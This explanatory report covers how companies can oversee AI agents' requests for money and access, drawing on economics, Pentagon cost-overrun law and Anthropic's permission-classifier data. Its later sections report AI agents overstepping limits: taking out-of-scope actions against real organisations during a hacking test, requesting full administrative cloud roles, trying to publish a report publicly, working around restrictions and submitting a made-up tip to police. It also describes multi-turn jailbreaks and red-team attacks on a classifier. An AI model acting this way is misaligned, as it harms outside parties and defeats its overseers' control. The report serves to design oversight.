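*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge such ideas. Ten AI safety researchers rated research proposals that a model had written, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues used these ratings to build 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

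The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models did no better than chance even at their highest effort, with scores as low as 41%.

The human figure needs some qualification, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before their discussions, barely more than chance. In the online debate about *TASTE*, a reader objected that the people had been allowed to talk to each other and the models hadn't. One of its creators accepted that it would be more exact to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The right answers are also only opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

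Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. An overseer who asks a controller to choose between extending a run and starting again should therefore ask twice, once with the options in each order, and average the answers.

Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A controller might make the same mistake with an agent that repeats the company's stated goals but has no workable plan.

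Models do much better when they can run an experiment and see the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt's score with less than half the computing power, though the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

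Predicting whether a project will succeed is a different task from choosing the next experiment, but an overseer can often replace the first with the second. Ramp's controllers could only approve or refuse requests. A controller could also be allowed to order a small test, such as the $100 trial of the half-finished pipeline, and decide after seeing the result.

### Setting up the controller

For the pipeline, the company's software could freeze the agent shortly before it reaches its limit and open a new conversation with a different model. That conversation would contain:

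- what the task is and how the company will measure success;
- measurements from the run, such as the pipeline's speed before and after the agent's changes;
- the share of similar extensions that succeeded in the past, and what they cost;
- the break-even chance, using a value that the finance staff have set.

It would leave out the agent's claim of an 80% chance and its explanation of why it needs the money. The agent may know something useful, for instance that one slow database query causes most of the remaining delay. The software can then measure the query and give the controller the result.

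The measured success rate probably matters more than the choice of model. All six of Ramp's controllers made perfect decisions when given the true probability of success, and most were close to guessing without it. If the records are good enough, the company may not need a language model for routine requests, since a few lines of code can compare a success rate with a break-even chance. A controller would then be worth using only if it noticed things the records miss, such as an agent that has been editing the same file for an hour.

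The company can test the controller by letting a random sample of runs continue regardless of what the controller decides. After a few months, it can compare the controller's decisions with approving every request and with using the success rate alone. The sample should come from the company's current agent, because Khullar and colleagues' results show how misleading a test on other models' work can be. It also needs to be fairly large, because even 100 runs leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way.

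A person should still decide on large requests, because the cost of a mistake grows with the request while the cost of a review stays about the same. Suppose an hour of an engineer's time costs $100 and would raise the chance of a correct decision from 67% to 80%. A wrong decision on the $4,000 request costs at least $4,000, so the review saves at least $520 on average. If a wrong decision would cost only $300, the review saves about $40 on average, which is less than the engineer's time costs. The reviewer should form a view before seeing the controller's answer, since people may be as easily swayed by a recommendation as the controllers were.

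Unusual requests also need a person, even when they are fairly small. If the agent wants to rebuild the pipeline in a way the company has never tried, the controller has no success rate from similar extensions and must rely on evidence from the run. Four of Ramp's six models did no better than guessing when they had only that evidence. A person may not predict the outcome much better, but can ask the finance staff what the result is worth, get a quote from another engineer, or decide that the company no longer needs the pipeline.

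## Which rules stop small approvals from adding up?

An overseer can judge every request sensibly and still pay too much for the whole task. In the running example, the pipeline agent spends its $10,000 and then asks for $4,000 at a time. Each request is worth approving if the chance of finishing the pipeline is above 10%. After eight approvals, the company has spent $42,000 on a pipeline that will save $40,000 at best.

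Bad estimates explain part of this, because an overseer who lowered their estimate of the chance of success after each failure might have stopped sooner. But if the costs of such tasks have a fat enough tail, all eight approvals can be correct even though nobody would have agreed to pay $42,000 at the start.

### Why a careful funder keeps paying

Economists call this problem the soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term for state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could ignore their losses because the state would cover them. A budget is soft when the recipient can later get more money than the funder would have agreed to at the start.

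Most explanations were political, since a government that closes a factory has to deal with the unemployed workers. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender interested only in profit can have the same problem.

Suppose a company has spent $10,000 on a task, and another $10,000 would produce a result worth $13,000. Continuing leaves the company $3,000 better off than stopping, because it loses $7,000 overall if it finishes and $10,000 if it stops. But it would have refused the task if it had known at the start that the full cost would be $20,000.

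In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the lender can't tell good projects from poor ones when it makes the first loan. Good projects finish with one loan, and poor ones need a second. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has. If hers is poor, she benefits personally from completing it, perhaps through her reputation, but is worse off if the lender stops it halfway, so she applies only if she expects the second loan. The lender would like to announce that it never makes second loans, but she has no reason to believe this, because both of them will gain from a second loan.

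Refusing to pay for a second stage can save a company a lot of money if teams believe it will refuse. Suppose ten teams each propose a $10,000 task for an agent. Five of the tasks are good and produce $20,000 each, and five are like the one above. If the company always pays for the second stage, it gains $50,000 on the good tasks and loses $35,000 on the poor ones, for a net gain of $15,000. If it always refuses and the same ten proposals arrive, it loses $50,000 on the poor tasks, which cancels its gain on the good ones. If its refusals keep all the poor proposals away, it gains the full $50,000. Refusing is better than paying if it deters more than 30% of the poor proposals.

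That result depends on the threat of cancellation deterring applicants. Dewatripont and Maskin note that an entrepreneur who benefits even from a cancelled project will apply anyway. The idea is harder to apply to AI agents, which usually don't choose their tasks and have little to lose when a run ends. A strict policy could still deter the people who propose tasks, or a supplier that has to refund its fee for unfinished work. If it deters nobody, each refusal just wastes $3,000.

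Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the capital between two lenders, so that the first can't make the second loan alone. The first lender can make a poor project more valuable by supervising it, but supervises less if it has to share the proceeds. In the example, the finished result might then be worth only $9,500, so a second loan of $10,000 would no longer pay. The entrepreneur therefore believes that the loan would be refused and doesn't apply.

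This remedy makes half-finished projects less valuable, which few companies would do on purpose. It also discourages slow but very profitable projects. In the model, capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects with modest returns when second loans are hard to get. An agent that knows it will never get an extension might similarly patch one slow query instead of rebuilding the pipeline, even if rebuilding would save far more.

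### Whether one yes makes the next more likely

Small approvals may add up because agreeing to something small makes people readier to agree to something large. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this in California in 1966. They telephoned some housewives and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards and listing the products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the second request.

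In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. When this was the first request, 17% agreed. Among people who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed.

Later studies found much smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the research in 1983 and described the effect as real but weak. Nearly half the studies found no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger's 1999 review also found a modest average effect, and identified conditions that can reverse it. One such condition is when the same person makes the second request right after the first, as an agent normally would.

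These experiments also differ from the pipeline case in that the second request was much larger than the first, while the pipeline agent keeps asking for the same amount. The arithmetic of remaining costs is therefore enough to explain eight approvals without assuming much of a foot-in-the-door effect.

AI overseers may be more vulnerable to a series of small requests. In 2024, Mark Russinovich and colleagues got language models to produce text they would normally refuse to write by starting with harmless questions and building on the models' own replies. Judging each request in a new conversation would remove the influence of earlier replies, but the overseer wouldn't know how much it had already approved unless the software supplied the total.

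### A law against creeping costs

The United States has more than 40 years of experience with a law on this problem. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 covers the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines two levels of cost growth, both measured per unit and after removing inflation:

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
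|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

A programme is in breach if it reaches either figure in a row of the table. Congress added the original baseline in 2006 because the Pentagon could update a programme's baseline as costs rose and measure the next increase from the new figure. Before that change, a programme that grew 14% five times, with a new baseline after each increase, would have nearly doubled in cost without a breach. With the original baseline, the third increase causes a significant breach and the fourth a critical one.

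The same thing happens with the pipeline if the company compares each request only with the total it has already approved:

| Request | Total if approved | Growth over the last approved total | Growth over the original $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | $18,000 | 29% | 80% |
| 3 | $22,000 | 22% | 120% |
| 4 | $26,000 | 18% | 160% |
| 5 | $30,000 | 15% | 200% |
| 6 | $34,000 | 13% | 240% |
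| 7 | $38,000 | 12% | 280% |
| 8 | $42,000 | 11% | 320% |

By the sixth request, growth over the latest total is below even the lower Pentagon threshold. This is because another $4,000 is a smaller share of a larger total, not because the agent has become more accurate. A moving baseline therefore gives less warning as the problem gets worse.

Cost per unit can mislead when the number of units changes. Suppose a programme spends $1 billion on development and then $10 million on each of 100 aircraft, for an average of $20 million. If the Pentagon halves the order, the average rises to $30 million and causes a critical breach, although no cost has overrun. A larger order lowers the average and can hide an overrun. A company that tracks only its cost per finished task could likewise fail to notice that an agent keeps adding tasks.

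#### What happens after a critical breach

After a critical breach, the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to find the cause and estimate what it would cost to finish the programme, both as planned and with reduced requirements. The secretary also has to estimate the cost of alternatives. Unless the secretary then certifies five things to Congress within 60 days of the deadline for a detailed cost report, the programme ends:

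1. Continuing is essential to national security.
2. No cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably.
3. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new estimate reasonable.
4. The programme matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its management can control the costs.

If the programme continues, the Pentagon must restructure it and withdraw the programme's most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a stage of development or production. The Pentagon generally can't sign new contracts or extend old ones for the programme until it grants a new approval.

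The fourth test is the most useful for an overseer because it requires naming the other work that will lose funding. It is much easier to assert that a programme is "essential to national security", since that claim has no number attached. The third test brings in an estimator from outside the programme, but the department that wants the weapon still makes the final decision.

#### The Sentinel missile

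Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a silo-based nuclear missile in service since the 1970s. In January 2024, the Air Force reported a critical breach, estimating that the cost per missile had grown by 37%. When the review ended in July, the Department of Defense estimated the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81% more than the September 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from the launch sites and control centres.

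Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* says this figure is in 2020 dollars and covers 659 missiles, which makes about $214 million each. Losey's *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives the original estimate as $77.7 billion and says the programme had been on track to cost about $160 billion. The Pentagon's lower total is for a "reasonably modified" programme, which probably explains the difference.

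William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified that Sentinel met all five tests. He also withdrew its approval for engineering and manufacturing development and ordered a restructuring.

The Air Force then substantially changed the plan that LaPlante had certified. It had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but in spring 2025 it decided that building new silos would be cheaper than repairing the old ones. It now plans 450 new silos, and *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that up to 120 of them could be on land the Air Force would first have to acquire.

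Work continued in the meantime. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) reported findings by Congress's auditors in February. The Air Force stacked an inert missile in September and expects the first flight tests in 2027, according to *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026). Losey puts the first operational missiles in the early 2030s rather than the original 2029.

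An official quoted in Wolfe (2026), *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, said the new development approval was close as of December 5, 2026. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures weren't ready. So the Sentinel programme has gone ahead for more than two years without the approval that LaPlante withdrew.

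The law lets the Pentagon revise even the original baseline after a critical breach. If it does so for Sentinel, later comparisons will exclude the 81% cost increase, and the programme's cost could rise by almost another quarter before the next critical breach.

Continuing may still have been the right decision. The Minuteman missiles are old, and the Pentagon may have been correct that it had no cheaper alternative. But a company that copied the process would need to recheck an agent's new plan if the agent changed it after approval.

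#### How often the Pentagon cancels

The Pentagon recorded 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). That is 2.4 a year, down from about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. Congress tightened the law in 2009, so the fall may partly reflect better planning.

The Pentagon rarely cancels a programme after a critical breach, though it ended the Navy Area missile defence programme in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* that the law applies too late and lets the defence secretary reinstate programmes however large their overruns.

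A low cancellation rate shows that a presumption of termination has little force when the department that wants to continue can set it aside with a letter. It doesn't prove that the law has failed, since programme managers may control costs to avoid a breach, and some overrunning programmes are worth finishing.

### Paying in stages

Venture capitalists use small approvals deliberately. They usually fund young companies in rounds and can stop after any of them. In a 1995 study of 794 venture-backed companies, Paul Gompers found that investors checked more often on companies that would leave them less to recover after a failure, such as those with few physical assets and a lot of research. Companies that eventually went public had received more money, in more rounds, than those that didn't.

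This fits the idea that investors use each round to drop weak companies. It doesn't prove that the rounds made the companies better, because investors give more money to companies that are already doing well.

Staging saves the funder money when it stops a project early. Suppose the pipeline is worth the corrected $22,700, the work costs $10,000, and the agent's approach has an even chance of working. Paying for everything at once gains the company $1,350 on average. If a $2,000 trial shows whether the approach works, the company avoids spending the other $8,000 half the time, and its average gain rises to $5,350.

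This differs from incremental capture because the company knows the trial's full price and purpose before it pays for anything. In the pipeline case, the agent said each time that $4,000 would finish the job, and nobody had decided what result would be a reason to stop.

The agent may also find ways to pass a trial that it should fail. If it did so in half the cases where the approach doesn't work, the average gain would fall from $5,350 to $3,350. Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha analysed this problem in 2003 and called it window dressing. An entrepreneur who knows that the investor may pull out has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are.

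Convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for shares, can stop an entrepreneur from exaggerating her results to keep a project alive. Good results make the investor more likely to take shares, and so to claim part of the future profits. If the terms are right, an entrepreneur who exaggerates gives away more than she gains.

A company could apply the same principle to an agent's supplier by basing the price of the remaining work on the supplier's progress report. If the supplier says that the pipeline is 80% complete after $10,000, the company offers $2,500 for the last 20%. Exaggerating progress would then reduce the supplier's next payment. This doesn't work as well with a company's own agent, which keeps no profit, so testing the agent's work on data it hasn't seen is better protection.

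### Staying just below a threshold

Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied this at a bank in 2002. When a borrower's risk rating became bad enough, the bank monitored the loan more closely or gave it to a different officer. Both measures reduced further commitment to failing borrowers. But loan officers seemed reluctant to lower a rating when doing so would trigger either measure.

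The bank's safeguards worked once triggered, but their weak point was that the officers whose decisions were under review controlled the trigger. If a company brings in a second reviewer whenever the overseer rates a run "high risk", the overseer may start rating doubtful runs "medium". A trigger based on the billing system's record of total spending is much harder to influence.

Weapons programmes have the same difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) cites some analysts who say programme managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach. The law also covers only "major" programmes, and the defence act for 2026 raised the dollar thresholds that define them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A programme below the new threshold can overrun by any percentage without a Nunn-McCurdy review. A company that exempts small tasks from its rules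 would need to check whether agents or teams start splitting large tasks into small ones.

### Comparing the rules

The evidence suggests six rules that a company could apply to its agents. Each has a weakness that people or agents could exploit, and each will sometimes hinder good work.

| Rule | What it prevents | How to get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling fixed at the start | Spending far more than the result is worth | Ask for a high ceiling | Ends some runs that are nearly finished |
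| One total for sub-agents and restarts | A new budget for every attempt | Call the work a new task | Record-keeping, and disputes over shared work |
| No resetting of the baseline | Large growth that looks small at each step | Pad the first estimate | Misleading when the company changes the task |
| Tests written in advance | Redefining success after a failure | Pass the test without solving the problem | Rejects work that pays off late |
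| Stopping as the default | Approval by inattention | Reuse the same justification | Delays good runs |
| A new decision-maker above a threshold | Approval by someone defending an earlier choice | Stay below the threshold | The reviewer's time |

#### Keeping one total and one baseline

The simplest protection is to compare total spending on a task with the first estimate. An agent that hands parts of its job to five sub-agents, each with a $3,000 limit, can spend $15,000 without any sub-agent exceeding its limit. A restart can also hide spending, because a cap on one session doesn't include what the last session cost. Restarting may still be the right decision, but the company should know it is paying for the same work again.

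The company can decide which requests belong in the same total by looking at the result they promise. If two requests claim the same $40,000 in savings, they count towards the same total, even if the agent calls one "phase two". For work that is hard to assign, such as a tool that several tasks use, an approximate split is good enough, because the total only has to show whether a task has become much more expensive than planned.

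When the company asks for extra work, comparing the total resources used with the first estimate becomes unfair, so the company should record the resources for that work separately and leave the original estimate unchanged. It can discourage padded first estimates by comparing them with what similar finished tasks used.

When a task's cost has grown far above its baseline, overseers have reason to investigate, but growth alone doesn't determine whether they should pay. A task at three times its first estimate may need only $500 more to finish. Overseers can use the growth to judge how much to trust the agent's latest estimate, and the revision test to check whether its estimates usually rise.

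#### Setting a ceiling that people will respect

A company can set a ceiling before the run begins by calculating when another $4,000 would no longer be worth paying. The earlier assumptions were a 20% chance that the task is beyond the agent and otherwise an exponentially distributed cost averaging $10,000. Under these assumptions, the ceiling is $26,000 if the pipeline is worth the promised $40,000, and $14,000 if it is worth $22,700. The company has to settle the value first, because an inflated promise would raise the ceiling.

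In about 6% of all such tasks, the agent could eventually finish but would need more than the $26,000 ceiling allows. With the $14,000 ceiling, the share is about 20%.

A spending ceiling is harder to argue with if it is written down before the first request. By the fifth request, the overseer has read five explanations of why the next $4,000 will be enough, and some of them may have been persuasive. An overseer who used the same assumptions at every request would stop at the same points without a ceiling, but those explanations may change the assumptions.

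The difficulty with a ceiling is the one in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. Suppose a run has reached $26,000, the pipeline is worth the full $40,000, and independent tests show a 90% chance that one more $1,000 step will finish it. Refusing would give up a net $35,000 on average. The company will probably make an exception, and it should. But if agents or teams come to expect exceptions, the ceiling will no longer limit what they spend.

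A sensible compromise is to allow one exception to the ceiling per task, based on evidence that doesn't come from the agent and approved by someone who didn't set the ceiling. Unspent money and any permissions granted should lapse when the run ends. A rigid ceiling makes more sense for outside suppliers, who can decide not to bid for work they can't finish within the price. For its own agents, a company should check whether strict refusals have reduced the number of poor proposals. If they haven't, the company is accepting the drawbacks of strictness without deterring poor proposals.

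#### Making approval take some effort

Stopping by default does little harm when a paused agent keeps its files, although charges for rented servers may continue and a deadline may pass. It would have forced a decision about Jenkins's wallet, which refilled itself. Ramp's results suggest that the default matters for AI overseers too.

Sentinel's history suggests that the default needs a demanding certification behind it. For the pipeline, the company could adapt the Pentagon's five tests into questions that need specific answers:

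1. What is the finished pipeline worth now, according to the finance staff?
2. What would the human engineer, or a fresh run, cost instead?
3. Who other than the agent has estimated the remaining cost?
4. Which task will lose the $4,000, and what was that task worth?
5. What will the agent do differently this time?

An overseer who answers the fifth question the same way at every request has a good reason to stop. If the agent changes its plan after approval, the company should ask all five questions again.

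Tests written in advance give the overseer more reliable evidence than these answers. The company could measure the pipeline's running time on records the agent hasn't seen, and decide beforehand what happens if the agent fails. Projects that take a long time to pay off need a different test early on. An agent that needs $4,000 to build a test copy can't show any savings yet, but it can show that the copy processes the company's records correctly.

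#### Bringing in someone else

Research on escalation gives mixed support for changing the decision-maker, so a company shouldn't rely on this rule alone. The total that triggers the change should include all earlier approvals. Otherwise an agent that needs $12,000 can ask for $4,000 three times without reaching a $5,000 threshold.

The company should also send the same reviewer a few randomly chosen requests from below the threshold, so that an overseer or agent who stays just under it can't count on avoiding review. If the reviewer rejects those requests much more often than the usual overseer does, the threshold is probably too high.

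## Does a request for access need a different test?

The company loses $4,000 if it gives the pipeline agent that much for tokens and the run fails. Suppose the agent instead asks for permission to write to the company's live database to install its faster version of the pipeline. This request has no price, but a faulty script could overwrite years of sales records, and the overseer can't tell from the request how large the loss could be.

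A permission also doesn't run out. The agent can spend the $4,000 only once, but a database password keeps working after the task ends, until somebody revokes it. The agent could use it to change a table unrelated to the pipeline, and anyone who found the password in the agent's files could use it too.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a model that used its access for more than the people who granted it intended. AISI was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did in such tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The task was a hacking challenge and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't indicate how often this would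 happen in ordinary office work. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

### The value of finding out first

The basic approval rule still holds for access, but overseers can easily overlook the option of waiting to learn more before they decide.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this option in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when its value is uncertain and the damage would be permanent. A government that leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but it can't restore the land once it has built. Arrow and Fisher showed that the government should therefore be slower to build when it expects to learn more, even if it is not averse to risk.

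Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gains $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains $773 on average in today's money, even though the company gives up the first year's sale.

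Now suppose that write access to the live database has a 90% chance of gaining the company $10,000 and a 10% chance of costing it $50,000 because the agent's script is faulty. Granting access now gains $9,000 − $5,000 = $4,000 on average. For $1,000, the company could first run the script on a copy of the database to find out whether the script is faulty. If it then grants access only for a sound script, it gains $9,000 − $1,000 = $8,000 on average. The request passes the usual test, but an overseer who approves it without this trial run gives up half of the average gain available to the company.

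Even a trial that catches 80% of faulty scripts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones produces an average gain of $6,100. However, a delay can cost more than the information is worth. With a perfect trial, the overseer should grant access immediately if the delay would cost the company more than $4,000. Waiting is also pointless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime.

The trial is worth less if the damage can be undone. If the company could restore its records from a backup for $2,000, granting access immediately would gain $9,000 − $200 = $8,800 on average. The $1,000 trial would then cost more than the $200 average loss it could prevent.

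These calculations need an estimate of the loss, which is often the hardest number to get. If a faulty script could cost the company $500,000, granting access without a trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below about 2%. A chance that small is hard to judge, so it's usually easier to limit what a faulty script can damage.

### Giving less access for less time

Under the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. If the pipeline agent needs to change three tables, the company can create a database account that can change only those three. If rebuilding those tables would cost the company $5,000, granting this narrower access immediately would gain $8,500 on average, compared with $4,000 for access to the whole database.

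Companies often grant people and programs far more access than they use. Microsoft reported in 2023 that accounts on the main cloud platforms used only about 1% of the permissions they held. That figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because Microsoft sells permission-management tools and a single administrator role can include thousands of permissions. The figure also predates the widespread use of AI agents.

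Agents may also ask for too much access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it. An agent trying to finish quickly may well prefer a broad role because it is less likely than a narrow one to lack something the task needs.

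An expiry date limits how long the company is exposed. Without one, a password needed for a two-hour job could still work a year later if nobody withdraws it. Cloud providers can issue credentials that stop working after an hour or so. The company should allow some margin, because a password that expires while the agent is installing the pipeline could leave the database half changed.

Read-only access is a good default, but it protects records only from damage. An agent that can read customer addresses and use the internet could publish the addresses, and the company couldn't take them back. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked that too.

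Reading a report and using the internet are both ordinary permissions, and an overseer who considered them separately might approve each. A cumulative spending total wouldn't reveal that the agent had both. The company also needs a current list of everything the agent can do, so that the overseer can check what a new permission would allow when combined with the existing ones.

Narrow access takes work to set up. A sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the system, is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If each change takes an engineer an hour, people will be tempted to grant everything at once. Companies can reduce that work by preparing a few standard sets of permissions for common jobs.

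### Sorting actions by whether a mistake is reversible and visible

An overseer can't review everything an agent does, so the company has to decide which actions need approval. Anthropic rated the harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, partly by whether anyone could reverse it. Overwriting a temporary file in the agent's workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

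The overseer should also consider whether anybody would notice the mistake. The table applies both questions to the pipeline.

| | People would notice quickly | The mistake could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The company can undo it | Editing code that has a saved history: allow | Changing how the pipeline rounds sales figures: allow, then compare the results with the old ones |
| The company can't undo it | Emailing every customer: ask a person first | Sending records to an outside website: block unless a person has checked the contents and the destination |

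A hidden mistake can become permanent. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted table only if somebody notices the deletion in that time. A script that corrupts a few records each night could therefore do more lasting harm than one that deletes the whole table, because somebody would notice the missing table the next morning.

The company can also make some actions safer before the agent takes them. It can save a copy of a table so that it can undo a change, and set up an automatic comparison of yesterday's and today's totals to reveal errors. The overseer can then allow the action without reading each command. Similarly, Claude Code's automated check looks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it.

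### How carefully people read permission prompts

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that this led people to stop paying close attention to what they approved, which it calls approval fatigue. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of these prompts.

Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the research firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

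The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

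Reducing the number of prompts would help, but probably not enough, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. It may be better for the overseer to review all the access a job needs when the agent presents its plan, instead of judging one command at a time. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many of them because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw any danger, but rejecting that many suggests that they read the plans.

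Reviewing the whole plan also makes it easier to see how small risks add up. If each of 50 permissions has an independent 1% chance of causing serious damage, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. An overseer who considers them one at a time sees only the 1% risks.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the prompts off. An overseer who gets tired of small requests may then grant far more access than the agent asked for. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some system commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program written in Python or JavaScript, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

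#### Letting software check the commands

The automated check that Anthropic tested is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%, and did equally well in long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so asking them to approve every command as well would have raised the total to only 89.6%.

This is a much better result than Ramp's controllers achieved when predicting which runs would succeed. The classifier's task was easier, because a command that deletes a database is visibly dangerous, while the log of an unfinished repair may contain no clear sign of how the run will end. So a company could reasonably use software to screen access requests even if it doesn't trust software to decide on budgets.

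The classifier also did well in real use, although the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

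Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research design attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If software handles the routine commands, the rest will be few enough for the overseer to read properly.

### When an agent works around a refusal

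Refusing more tokens ends the run, but an agent that is denied a permission can keep working and look for another way to do the same thing. This is often useful, for example when the agent can't install one program and finds another that the company already allows.

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In some cases a model submitted a sensitive form, and in others it reached data that should have required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

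Most of these actions were what Anthropic calls persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude, when it can't complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An overseer therefore can't assume an agent will accept a refusal. The cases come from an internal review that looked for this behaviour, so they don't show how common it is.

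The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and investigators never received it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable".

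Nobody had refused Haiku permission to send the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions will usually omit something, so it is safer to list what the agent may do and block everything else when the actions are ones nobody can undo. This will sometimes stop useful work, but the agent can then ask the overseer to add an action to the list.

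#### Making a refusal effective

If an overseer refuses a request for access but doesn't block it, the refusal works only if the agent obeys. For example, an agent that is refused write access to a database can still change the records if it can read a file containing the password. The company has to remove the password or make the database reject the agent's account. The refusal should also cover changing the records by any method, because an agent that can't use one program may try another.

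Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code is more lenient after it blocks a command, and lets the agent look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

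Ending the task makes sense when the agent tries to access something it should never see, such as customers' payment details. For minor restrictions, limiting repeated attempts wastes less work. Either way, the overseer should know about the blocked attempts before deciding on the agent's next request. An agent that has tried four routes to the live database may just be stuck, but it shouldn't get broader access until somebody has checked why it kept trying.

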